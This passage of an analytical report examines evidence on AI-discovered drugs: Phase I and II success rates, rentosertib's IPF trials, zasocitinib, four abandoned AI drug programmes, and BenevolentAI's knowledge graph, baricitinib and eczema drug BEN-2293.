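Roland argues in AI's favour that the extra drugs passing Phase I can't be useless, because the Phase II success rate did not drop. The reasoning is sound, but testing it requires a lot of data. Reliably distinguishing a 20% Phase II success rate from a 29% one takes about 185 drugs that have finished Phase II, far more than the eight or ten in the published counts. The 2024 paper's four successes in ten mildly support the argument. If every extra drug were useless, a Phase I rate of 87.5% would imply a Phase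 II rate of about 17%, and ten drugs would then produce four or more successes only about 8% of the time. It seems more likely than not that some of the Phase I advantage would carry through to approvals, but how much is still a guess.

### One small dataset, repeated

The 80 to 90% figure is repeated so often that readers could easily think several groups have confirmed it. In December 2025 PitchBook, which tracks private investment, published a year-end report whose "early analysis" gives AI-native biotechs a Phase I success rate of 80 to 90%, compared with 40 to 65% for the industry, and a Phase II rate of 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* presents the report as new evidence, but all of these numbers had already appeared in the 2024 paper.

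BioSpace also reports that AI-focused biotechs have completed "just 10 clinical trials so far". That can't be the total, because 24 molecules had completed Phase I two years earlier. But it matches the number of Phase II molecules in the 2024 paper, so PitchBook was almost certainly reusing BCG's data.

PitchBook drew a more optimistic conclusion than BCG from the same results. BCG compared the 40% success rate in Phase II with a historical range of 30 to 40% and called it ordinary. PitchBook compared it with 29%, counted it as an improvement, and projected that the overall probability of success could rise from about 8% to 18%. PitchBook probably got 18% by multiplying 85% for Phase I by 40% for Phase II and by BIO's rates for the later stages, which gives exactly that figure. If so, about half of the projected gain comes from Phase II and depends on one extra success, since four of the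 ten AI drugs succeeded and about three of ten ordinary drugs would have.

Other accounts of the result leave out the sample size. TipRanks' *Success Rate as High as 90% for AI-Discovered Drugs*, written for investors, puts the top of the range in its headline and says the findings come from over 100 biotech firms. BCG screened that many companies, but the success rate comes from 24 molecules. *Digital Alchemy*, a 2025 scientific review, cites the Phase I comparison as evidence of "improved success rates" but omits the number of molecules and the accompanying Phase II result. 2 Minute Medicine's *AI-designed drugs hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* (2026) presents the 90% figure as new.

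Some reviews are more cautious than the headlines. *Redefining drug discovery* reports the count of 21 out of 24 but warns against treating it as proof that AI can solve clinical development. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, from 2025, concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress through trials at rates similar to conventional ones, which fits the Phase II figures better than the Phase I figures.

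Medspark, an industry tracker, seems to have counted only the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I by December 2023 as the AI-designed drugs then in clinical development. IntuitionLabs quotes it as saying that the number rose sevenfold, from "roughly two dozen in late 2023" to over 173 in early 2026, but 67 of BCG's 75 molecules were still in trials in 2023. Measured from 67, the increase would be about two and a half times, and some of that could come from Medspark using a looser definition of an AI-designed drug.

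## Which AI-discovered drugs have worked in patients, and which have failed?

As of 18 November 2026, no drug generally considered AI-discovered had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A week later, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous online tally, showed no approvals by either the FDA or the European Medicines Agency.

In May 2022 the FDA approved baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, a use that BenevolentAI had proposed two years earlier. If new uses for old drugs count, one AI discovery has already been approved. The trackers leave baricitinib out, presumably because doctors were prescribing it long before any software suggested it for COVID-19.

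How many drugs look close to approval also depends on what counts as AI-discovered. The anonymous site lists only one that has reached Phase III, Insilico's lung drug rentosertib, apparently because the site requires AI to have chosen both the target and the molecule. AIAIAI.FYI also lists GB-0895, an asthma antibody that patients would receive every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. The target, TSLP, was already known, and another company sells an antibody against it. GB-0895 has two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. Some of the best-funded companies are much further behind. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to anyone by November.

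### How software picked rentosertib's target

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. A third drug, nerandomilast, won US approval in October 2025, and one analyst called its likely impact "modest", according to PharmaVoice.

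*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's scientists searched for a target. They gave PandaOmics, the company's target-finding software, molecular data from IPF patients' tissue, along with scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trial records. The software ranked genes with several different algorithms and combined their scores.

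The team had tested the method with what they call the "time machine approach", training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This is a sensible check against hindsight, but it measures whether the software can predict what interests the industry, and most targets that do never lead to a drug.

People restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group, and filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could block the protein. A kinase called TNIK came first among the top five. An earlier account on Springer Nature Communities, also by Insilico's scientists, describes the team selecting TNIK for thorough study from 20 proposed targets.

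Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years and had already published the structures of two inhibitors attached to it. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research linking TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive fibrosis. But nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF, which counted in its favour under the novelty filter. The AI connected a known cancer target with a lung disease, working from a list that people had shaped. That is still a more ambitious contribution than designing another molecule for a target that competitors have already tested in the same disease.

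### How software designed the molecule

Insilico then used its chemistry software, Chemistry42, which ran 30 generative models in parallel, according to Steptoe. The chemists told it to design molecules for the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, because many successful kinase drugs bind in the same place. They also required a hydrogen bond with a specific amino acid and favoured structures that reached deep into a greasy cavity behind the pocket.

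The first compounds bound tightly but would have made poor drugs. Liver extracts broke them down quickly, they hardly dissolved, and they interfered with enzymes that the liver uses to clear other medicines. The team needed another round of design and testing to fix these problems, as chemists do in most projects, and that work produced rentosertib.

In laboratory tests, rentosertib blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase, halving its activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar. It also blocked several others at concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar, including TGFBR1 and DDR1, which also help to drive fibrosis. Blocking them could benefit patients, but it makes the drug a weaker test of the software's choice of target, since any benefit might come partly from these other kinases.

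### The Phase IIa trial of rentosertib

A Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found no safety problem serious enough to stop the project, and a separate Phase I trial in China gave similar results. Insilico then ran a Phase IIa trial, GENESIS-IPF, at 22 hospitals in China. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. The trial mainly tested safety, with lung function as a secondary measure. The table gives the safety results from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

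| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The headline result was a rise in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients taking 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6 mL). An increase is unusual in this disease, so doctors had good reason to be interested.

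What matters is the difference between the groups, which is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 mL. Its uncertainty can be estimated from the two published intervals, which extend about 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL either side of their averages:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about −11 mL to +249 mL, which only just includes zero. This rough calculation doesn't adjust for differences between the groups at the start, but it shows that the trial alone doesn't establish that rentosertib improves breathing. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, writes that the Phase IIa trial answered the question of whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule. The trial did show that AI can help produce a molecule fit to test in patients, but it is still unclear whether TNIK was a good target.

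### One patient in the placebo group

Insilico had first announced the results in November 2024. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported a fall of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, much larger than in the published paper. The figure for the 60 mg group was the same in both, so the advantage over placebo shrank from 161 mL in the announcement to 119 mL in the paper.

One placebo patient may explain the change. *Nature Medicine* also published an analysis that left out two patients, one of them on placebo, whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. Insilico Medicine says this made their starting values uncertain. If the 2024 announcement left out the placebo patient, the other 16 lost a total of 16 × 62.3 = 997 mL, whereas all 17 lost 17 × 20.3 = 345 mL. The missing patient would then have gained about 650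 mL, which fits well with a starting measurement that was far too low, though this explanation is inferred from the averages.

If it is right, the evidence for the drug is stronger than the published averages suggest. In a trial this small, a single extreme value also adds a lot of random variation. Without it, the interval for the difference would run from roughly 60 to 260 mL, well above zero, so the conclusion depends on how one patient is handled. It is reasonable to leave out a patient with an unreliable starting measurement, but there is also good reason to keep everyone in the main analysis, since researchers who can choose whom to exclude after seeing the results can often make them look better.

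### Side effects and other signs

Insilico's 2025 announcement described serious adverse events as rare, but seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg (39%) had one, compared with three of the 17 on placebo (18%). The 60 mg group also had the best lung-function result. Chance alone would produce a gap in adverse events at least this large in about 15% of trials of this size, so the gap doesn't prove harm. The company promoted only the lung-function result, which should be treated with the same caution.

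The most common problems were low potassium, signs of liver trouble and diarrhoea. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were also the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Insilico says all the adverse events resolved once patients stopped taking the drug. That is reassuring, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks, and IPF patients might have to take the drug for years.

Blood tests gave some evidence that the drug reduces scarring. *AI Meets IPF*, published by Springer Nature Communities, reports that levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making collagen, fell most in the 60 mg group, and that patients with larger falls in COL1A1 tended to have better lung function. These analyses were exploratory, and when many proteins are measured, some will track lung function by chance. The article describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive", though coughing seemed to improve at the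 highest dose.

Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, noted that each group was relatively small and that larger studies needed to confirm the findings. Twelve weeks is also short, since late-stage trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year or more.

### The Phase III trial of rentosertib

In 2024 Insilico was planning a global Phase IIb trial of about 270 patients, in three groups of 90, with longer treatment. It later decided to skip that stage in China and go straight to Phase III, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. This could save a couple of years, but it also means that Insilico's choice of dose is based largely on results from groups of 18 people.

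Insilico Medicine announced the Phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026 and reported the first patient's dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks. It will measure how fast forced vital capacity declines and, as a secondary measure, how long patients go before their disease gets worse. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

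A trial of 320 people can detect a large benefit but might miss a modest one. The intervals from Phase IIa imply that individual changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of about 180 mL. If they vary equally in Phase III and half of the patients get the drug, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × 180 × √(2/160) ≈ 56 mL

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, as in the usual formula for trial size. Changes over a full year will probably vary more. If the standard deviation doubled, the detectable difference would be about 113 mL, which is nearly the entire gap seen in Phase IIa. Early estimates from small trials also tend to shrink, because companies take forward the drugs that happened to do well.

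Other companies have run much larger trials in this disease. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a Phase III trial of Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant in about 1,255 adults, split equally between placebo and two doses. In October 2026 the company announced that the lower dose had significantly improved lung capacity over 52 weeks. The higher dose also slowed the decline, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The company hadn't yet released the size of either effect. Even groups of around 400 people didn't show a neat relation between dose and benefit, which is a reason not to read much into the highest dose of rentosertib doing best.

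Another limitation is that the trial was run in China. The researchers think their patients resembled IPF patients elsewhere, but they called for larger studies with patients "from around the globe". Insilico also set up a Phase IIa trial in the United States, which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes as a 12-week study of 60 people. In 2024, the company estimated in the trial's registry entry that the main data would be complete in February 2026. Yet in its July announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) based its case for Phase III on the Chinese results. The American trial could be a useful check because it tests the same drug with a similar design in a different population.

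### Zasocitinib's strong results

Zasocitinib has much better evidence that it works. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nearly 3,000 people took part in the Phase III research, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). A difference of almost 60 percentage points in trials of that size can't plausibly be due to chance.

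A trial against a rival drug is more informative about the molecule. Zasocitinib was tested against deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu and which blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had outperformed deucravacitinib. That autumn, Linda Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, reported at a dermatology congress that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. For every four or five people treated with zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, about one more would have completely clear skin.

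Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it blocks IL-23, an immune signal that depends on TYK2. Selectivity was one of the main properties Nimbus and Schrödinger tried to improve with their simulations, so the result is good evidence that computer-aided design can produce a better drug for a known target. However, each company's choice of dose could explain some of the difference.

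Zasocitinib provides very little evidence about whether software can choose targets, because Nimbus picked TYK2 on existing genetic evidence and deucravacitinib had shown that blocking the enzyme treats psoriasis. The FDA has given the application priority review, a faster track for drugs that could be a significant improvement, and should decide in mid-March 2027. pharmaphorum describes zasocitinib as a hoped-for blockbuster, so an approval would matter commercially whether or not the drug counts as AI-discovered.

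### A vaccine that an algorithm designs for each patient

Moderna and Merck's personalised cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, succeeded in Phase III in 2026. Algorithms are essential to the vaccine, but their role is very different from the one they played in developing rentosertib.

After surgeons remove a patient's tumour, a laboratory reads the DNA of the tumour and of the patient's healthy cells, and software finds the mutations that occur only in the cancer. An algorithm predicts which of the resulting protein fragments the patient's immune system is most likely to recognise, and selects up to 34 of them. Moderna makes a strand of messenger RNA with the instructions for those fragments. The patient's cells produce the fragments, which should train immune cells to attack any cancer left behind. Patients also receive Merck's drug Keytruda, which releases one of the immune system's natural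 brakes.

The earlier Phase IIb trial enrolled 157 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. Adding the vaccine to Keytruda reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 44% compared with Keytruda alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 69% reduction to a 2% increase, so it only just included no effect, as in Insilico's lung trial. The Phase III success suggests that the early benefit was real.

An AI-native biotech claims that its software found one target or molecule that will help many people with the same disease. Moderna's algorithm makes a new selection for each patient, so hardly any two people receive the same vaccine. The algorithm doesn't discover a mechanism that other drugs could use, and it saves time during manufacturing, after the company has designed the general treatment.

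The comparison with Keytruda alone tests the whole vaccine, including the choice of fragments, the messenger RNA and the particles that carry it into cells, so it can't show how much the algorithm contributes. A simpler rule, such as choosing the mutated proteins that the tumour makes in the largest amounts, might do nearly as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare vaccines designed by the two methods in patients. The Phase III result is good news for patients and for this type of vaccine, but adding it to a tally of AI-discovered drugs would confuse two different uses of software.

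### Why companies dropped four AI drugs

Sumitomo's abandonment of DSP-1181 and the failure of BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 are probably the best-known setbacks. Four more drugs from prominent companies have since been dropped. They had very different origins and were stopped for different reasons.

| Drug | Company | Disease | Contribution of AI or computing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
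| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | solid tumours | designed the molecule | October 2023 |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | chose the target | December 2024 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | malformed blood vessels in the brain | proposed a use for a known compound | May 2025 |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | acute myeloid leukaemia | designed the molecule, largely with physics | August 2025 |

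#### REC-994: a hint that faded

REC-994, Recursion's most advanced drug, was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The idea came from university research in which the company's founders switched off a disease-linked gene in human blood-vessel cells, added roughly 2,000 known compounds one at a time, and photographed the cells. They used image-analysis software to look for compounds that made the diseased cells look healthy again. REC-994 was one of the best, and it also reduced the number of lesions in mice.

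The Phase II trial compared two doses with placebo in 62 patients over a year. In September 2024 Recursion reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans suggested smaller lesions at the higher dose. But patients and their doctors had not reported any clear improvement. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend on the scans, and the company ended the programme in May 2025. PharmaVoice reports that these results, together with a setback for a drug for a genetic tumour disease, led Recursion to cut back its pipeline.

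The evidence suggests that REC-994 failed because of its mechanism rather than its safety. Making a cell look normal under a microscope, or helping a mouse with an artificial version of the disease, evidently didn't predict a benefit in people. Scannell calls this problem low predictive validity. It is also possible that too little of the compound reached the lesions, in which case the molecule itself would be part of the problem. The failure is a reason for caution about rentosertib, because REC-994 also had a good safety result and an encouraging secondary measure at the highest dose in a small trial, and that apparent benefit disappeared with time.

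Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, a drug it licensed from Takeda after its software suggested a new use for it in familial adenomatous polyposis. The disease causes hundreds or thousands of polyps in the bowel, which can turn into cancer. PharmaVoice reports that patients' polyp burden fell by a median of 43% over three months, and most patients still had a reduction 12 weeks after stopping the drug. The trial had no placebo group, so it is harder to tell how much of the change the drug caused, but polyps rarely shrink this much by themselves. There is no approved medicine for the disease. The trial should finish in 2027. If the result holds up, it would be a success for the same general approach that produced REC-994.

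#### VRG50635: human data and the wrong target

Verge Genomics started from human data instead of animal models, as critics of AI drug discovery often recommend. The company analysed gene activity in brain and spinal cord tissue from people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its software pointed to PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and dispose of waste, and Verge developed the drug VRG50635 to block it.

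Verge tested the drug in people with ALS, found no early signs of benefit, and stopped development in December 2024. PharmaVoice describes the outcome as a failure to get beyond Phase I, which is a little misleading because the trial was already looking for benefit in patients.

VRG50635 most likely failed because it aimed at the wrong target, although an early trial can't prove this. The patients may already have lost too many nerve cells for any drug to help, or the treatment may have been too short. A more basic difficulty is that tissue from people who have died of ALS shows the final state of the disease, which includes both changes that caused the damage and the body's reactions to it. A machine-learning model that compares diseased tissue with healthy tissue can find both kinds of change but can't tell them apart. Human data may still be the best place to start looking for a target,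 but the failure of VRG50635 suggests that they aren't always enough to find the right one.

#### EXS-21546: a quick answer to a doubtful question

EXS-21546, which Exscientia found in an eight-month search, blocks the A2A receptor on immune cells. Many tumours surround themselves with adenosine, which suppresses immune cells by acting on this receptor, so blocking the receptor should let the cells attack the tumour. Other companies had been pursuing the idea for years.

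In October 2023 Exscientia wound down its trial in cancer patients, saying that new results from competitors and its own modelling suggested it would be hard to find a dose that was both effective and safe. It then focused its spending on other cancer drugs.

Exscientia stopped the trial before it could show whether EXS-21546 worked, so it wasn't a direct test of the molecule. The stated reason suggests the problem was mainly the target, since the competitors' drugs were different molecules with the same purpose. Business also played a part, because a richer company might have carried on. Stopping early was arguably a good decision, and the company's models may deserve some credit for it. But the eight-month search did not improve the odds that blocking the receptor would treat cancer, which is Koller's objection to relying on faster chemistry.

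#### SGR-2921: two deaths

SGR-2921 failed on safety. Schrödinger designed it to block CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to start copying their DNA. Cancer cells copy their DNA constantly, so they should be more vulnerable than most healthy cells. The Phase I trial enrolled people with acute myeloid leukaemia whose disease had come back or not responded to other treatment.

Schrödinger ended the SGR-2921 programme in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to two patients' deaths. The company had seen signs that the drug acted against the leukaemia, but new leukaemia drugs usually have to work alongside existing ones, and Schrödinger thought the deaths would make such combinations difficult to develop.

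It is unclear whether SGR-2921 did the damage by blocking CDC7 or by acting on something else in the body. A different molecule might be safer in the second case, but if blocking CDC7 also harms healthy cells that divide quickly, even a better-designed inhibitor would have the same problem. Only further research on CDC7 inhibitors could determine which explanation is right, and these patients were already so ill that the cause of even a single death can be hard to establish.

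Schrödinger used the same kind of physics-based simulation for SGR-2921 as for zasocitinib. A tally of AI-discovered drugs should therefore either include both, with zasocitinib as a success and SGR-2921 as a failure, or exclude both.

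## What did BenevolentAI promise, and what did its technology do?

BenevolentAI told investors that its drugs would be more likely to succeed than those found in the usual way. Its eczema drug, BEN-2293, is one of the best-known failures in AI drug discovery. Kenneth Mulvany and his co-founders started the company in 2013. By the end of 2021, it had a London headquarters, laboratories in Cambridge, about 300 scientists and technologists, and more than 20 drug programmes.

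In 2021, BenevolentAI was preparing to go public by merging with Odyssey Acquisition, a listed shell company. In *Odyssey announces agreement to combine with BenevolentAI* (2021), the two companies promised drugs with "a higher probability of clinical success" than traditional methods could deliver. Joanna Shields, BenevolentAI's chief executive, spoke of "more effective medicines, faster". On cost, the companies said only that AI could "drive efficiencies across the drug discovery process".

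They valued the market for the existing pipeline at more than $30 billion but put no number on the gain in speed, cost or success rate. Insilico's claim of 13 months per candidate, by contrast, is specific enough to check. BenevolentAI had only one drug of its own in human trials at the time, so the higher success rate it claimed was a forecast. The company set itself one deadline, aiming to launch its first product in the second half of the 2020s, according to Odyssey Acquisition's *Addendum to the Shareholder Circular* (2022).

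### How the knowledge graph worked

BenevolentAI's main tool was a knowledge graph, a database of entities such as genes, diseases and drugs, and the relations researchers have reported between them. One entry might record that a certain drug blocks a certain protein, and another that the protein takes part in inflammation. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, by Smith, Oechsle and colleagues at BenevolentAI (2021), describes how the company built the graph by combining dozens of biomedical databases and adding relations that software had extracted from scientific papers. Nearly 20% of the relations came from papers alone.

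The next step was to look for links that nobody had reported. If a gene affects several processes that go wrong in a disease, it may affect the disease too, even if no paper has connected the two. A link-prediction program scores each missing gene–disease link and ranks the genes.

As a made-up example, suppose the graph contains 1,000 biological processes, ten of which are linked to the disease. Neither of the two genes below is directly linked to the disease.

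| | Well-studied gene | Obscure gene |
|---|---|---|
| Processes linked to the gene | 200 | 4 |
| Of those, processes also linked to the disease | 3 | 2 |
| Number expected by chance | 200 × 10 / 1,000 = 2 | 4 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 1.5 | 50 |

A program that only counts shared processes will rank the well-studied gene first, because it shares three with the disease and the obscure gene shares two. But the well-studied gene is linked to a fifth of all the processes in the graph, so it would share about two with almost any disease. The obscure gene shares 50 times as many as expected by chance, which makes it the more interesting lead.

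BenevolentAI knew about this problem. When its software searched papers for proteins mentioned alongside a phrase, it used both the raw count and a score that adjusts for how often the protein and the phrase each appear separately. That score is based on the logarithm of the ratio in the table's last row. With this correction, though, two mistaken entries would be enough to put the obscure gene on top. The correction also doesn't help with genes that nobody has studied, because they have no links to count.

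More advanced programs learn from the whole pattern of links instead of counting shared neighbours. Programmers typically train such a program by hiding some known links and rewarding it for recovering them. Well-studied genes supply most of the known links, so these programs can have the same bias.

The software sometimes misreads papers. Smith and colleagues list the human proteins with the most links to the new coronavirus in their graph. ACE2, which the virus uses to enter cells, came first, and CDSN, a skin protein with no obvious part in a lung infection, came second. The software probably confused CDSN with the virus's spike protein, because "S" is both an alternative name for the CDSN gene and the standard abbreviation for the spike protein.

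This is one reason scientists had to review the rankings. They judged whether the biology made sense and whether a drug could act on the target, then tested the best ideas in the laboratory. BenevolentAI (2023) reported in its annual results that in 2022 it added a tool to help with this review, which also covered competitors and patents. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an expert user may bring the bias back by steering the search towards areas that are already well understood.

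### An arthritis drug for COVID-19

The graph's best-known success came from a search for an existing drug to treat the new coronavirus. In January 2020 the graph contained little about the virus, so the team used software to extract about 40,000 relations from recent papers and add them. They identified the 556 human proteins most closely connected with the infection, mapped how these proteins affect one another, and searched the literature for proteins often mentioned together with viruses entering cells.

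A small cluster that stood out included AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material from outside. The team suspected that the virus was using this route and that blocking it would slow the infection. They also wanted to calm the overactive immune response seen in severe cases, so they searched the graph for approved drugs that acted on both a group of 31 proteins involved in cell entry and a group of 75 involved in inflammatory signals.

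The query returned 16 drugs. Nine bound the cell-entry enzymes too weakly to be useful. For the other seven, the team compared the amount needed to block the enzymes with the amount that reaches a patient's blood at a normal dose. The table shows this comparison for four of the seven, calculated from the binding data in the paper.

| Drug | Concentration that occupies half of AAK1 in a test tube | Estimated equivalent in cells | Peak free concentration in blood |
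|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 nM | 26 to 66 nM | 68 nM |
| Sunitinib | 11 nM | 11 to 55 nM | 8 nM |
| Fedratinib | 35 nM | 1,000 to 3,500 nM | 170 nM |
| Ruxolitinib | 3,500 nM | about 25,000 nM | 45 nM |

Baricitinib, which Eli Lilly sold for rheumatoid arthritis, was the only one of the seven likely to block AAK1 at an ordinary dose. The margin was narrow, and Smith and colleagues admit that their method of estimating the drugs' strength in cells is "not very accurate". Baricitinib also strongly blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals. The search took 48 hours, and the team proposed the drug in a letter to *The Lancet* in early February 2020. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness summarised the letter that week in *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (2020).

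### What the trials found

The first results came from small studies, some without a control group. The first large randomised trial, ACTT-2, compared baricitinib plus the antiviral remdesivir with remdesivir alone in 1,033 hospital patients. Among those who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, the typical time to recovery was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it. Across the trial, 5.1% of patients on baricitinib died, compared with 7.8% of the others, according to BenevolentAI's *FDA grants emergency use authorisation for baricitinib in hospitalised COVID-19 patients* (2020). The company described this as a 35% lower death rate. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 percentage points fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, so ACTT-2 alone didn't show that the drug saved lives.

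Eli Lilly's COV-BARRIER trial gave stronger evidence. Of the 764 patients who received baricitinib on top of usual care, 62 died (8.1%), compared with 100 of the 761 who didn't receive it (13.1%). That is about one fewer death for every 20 people treated. Most of the patients were also taking steroids, so baricitinib seemed to provide a benefit beyond that of standard treatment. But the trial's main measure was whether patients got worse, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

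The British RECOVERY trial, with 8,156 patients, later found a smaller benefit. About 12% of patients on baricitinib died, compared with 14% of those on usual care. Nearly all the patients were taking steroids. Together, the trials show that the drug almost certainly reduces deaths, though probably by less than the 38% found in COV-BARRIER.

The FDA authorised baricitinib for emergency use with remdesivir in November 2020, nine months after the letter, and fully approved it for some hospital patients in May 2022.

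### What baricitinib's success shows

BenevolentAI published its prediction before any trial had begun, so it wasn't hindsight. The company named only one drug. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose knowledge graph produced a list of 41, including steroids, which work, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally doesn't. For repurposing, this is about as good a demonstration as a single case can provide. But one correct prediction can't establish a success rate, and people made many of the important choices, from the search terms to the final comparison of doses.

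The trials also don't show whether the more original half of the idea was right, that baricitinib fights the virus itself by blocking AAK1. Doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation, and that alone could explain why fewer patients died. The ACTT-4 trial compared it with the steroid dexamethasone, giving both groups remdesivir, and stopped early because it was unlikely to find a difference. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect matters only when patients aren't already taking an antiviral such as remdesivir. This is possible, but the trials differed in other ways. Comparing baricitinib with ruxolitinib would be a better test, because ruxolitinib blocks the same inflammatory enzymes but hardly affects AAK1.

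The case is much weaker evidence of how well the system could discover new drugs. Eli Lilly already had a safe molecule, a known dose and a factory making the pills. A new drug needs all of these, as well as a target that matters in the disease. The World Economic Forum (2020) pointed out that BenevolentAI had built the system to discover new drugs, not to find uses for old ones, and took this as a sign of AI's potential. But this also means that the best-known result came from a task the system wasn't designed for. Smith and colleagues write that the search "does not reflect BenevolentAI's typical approach to de-novo drug discovery".

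The company's management was less careful. In its half-year results, BenevolentAI (2022) called the full approval "further clinical validation of our approach". BenevolentAI (2024) described baricitinib as "the only FDA-approved drug derived through AI technologies", although the company had used AI to propose a new use for the drug, which was created without it.

### Why a skin cream might stop eczema

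BEN-2293 was a much better test of what investors were paying for, because BenevolentAI's software had suggested the target and the company had designed the molecule. The drug was a cream for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, and it blocks three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, which respond to growth factors that nerve cells need. Drug companies knew these receptors mainly as cancer targets.

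Existing research gave the idea some support. Nerve growth factor, which acts on TrkA, makes sensory nerves in the skin grow and become more sensitive, and those nerves carry the feeling of itch. Some immune cells involved in inflammation also have Trk receptors. Blocking all three Trk receptors might therefore calm both the nerves and the immune cells. That would help because scratching an itch damages the skin and causes more inflammation. According to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*, the company also hoped the drug would cause fewer side effects than existing ones.

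A cream made sense because Trk receptors have important functions elsewhere in the nervous system. BenevolentAI (2021) announced that February that it had dosed the first patient, and said it had designed the drug so that little would enter the rest of the body. In the same release, the company called the drug "best in class" before anyone knew whether it worked.

As with Verge's ALS drug, the risk was that the treatment would target a consequence of the disease rather than its cause, because inflammation may be what makes the skin produce more nerve growth factor. Itch and inflammation also involve other signals, which could continue without Trk. A knowledge graph can record all these connections, but it can't show how much a patient would improve if a drug removed one of them.

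BenevolentAI said an early part of the trial showed a "trend" towards a meaningful effect. That word usually means the result could easily be due to chance. The company hoped the next part would persuade a larger company to license the drug, but in April 2023 it reported that the cream had relieved neither itch nor inflammation.

### Seven targets for AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, the British-Swedish drug company, offers a more independent view of the technology because its scientists could judge the proposed targets themselves. It began working with BenevolentAI in 2019 on chronic kidney disease and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. In January 2022 the companies extended the agreement for three years and added heart failure and lupus.

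AstraZeneca accepted two targets in 2021, three in 2022 and two in 2024, making seven. By September 2023 it was pursuing four of the first five, according to BenevolentAI's *Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). It had also presented laboratory evidence for one of the lung targets, a protein called serum response factor.

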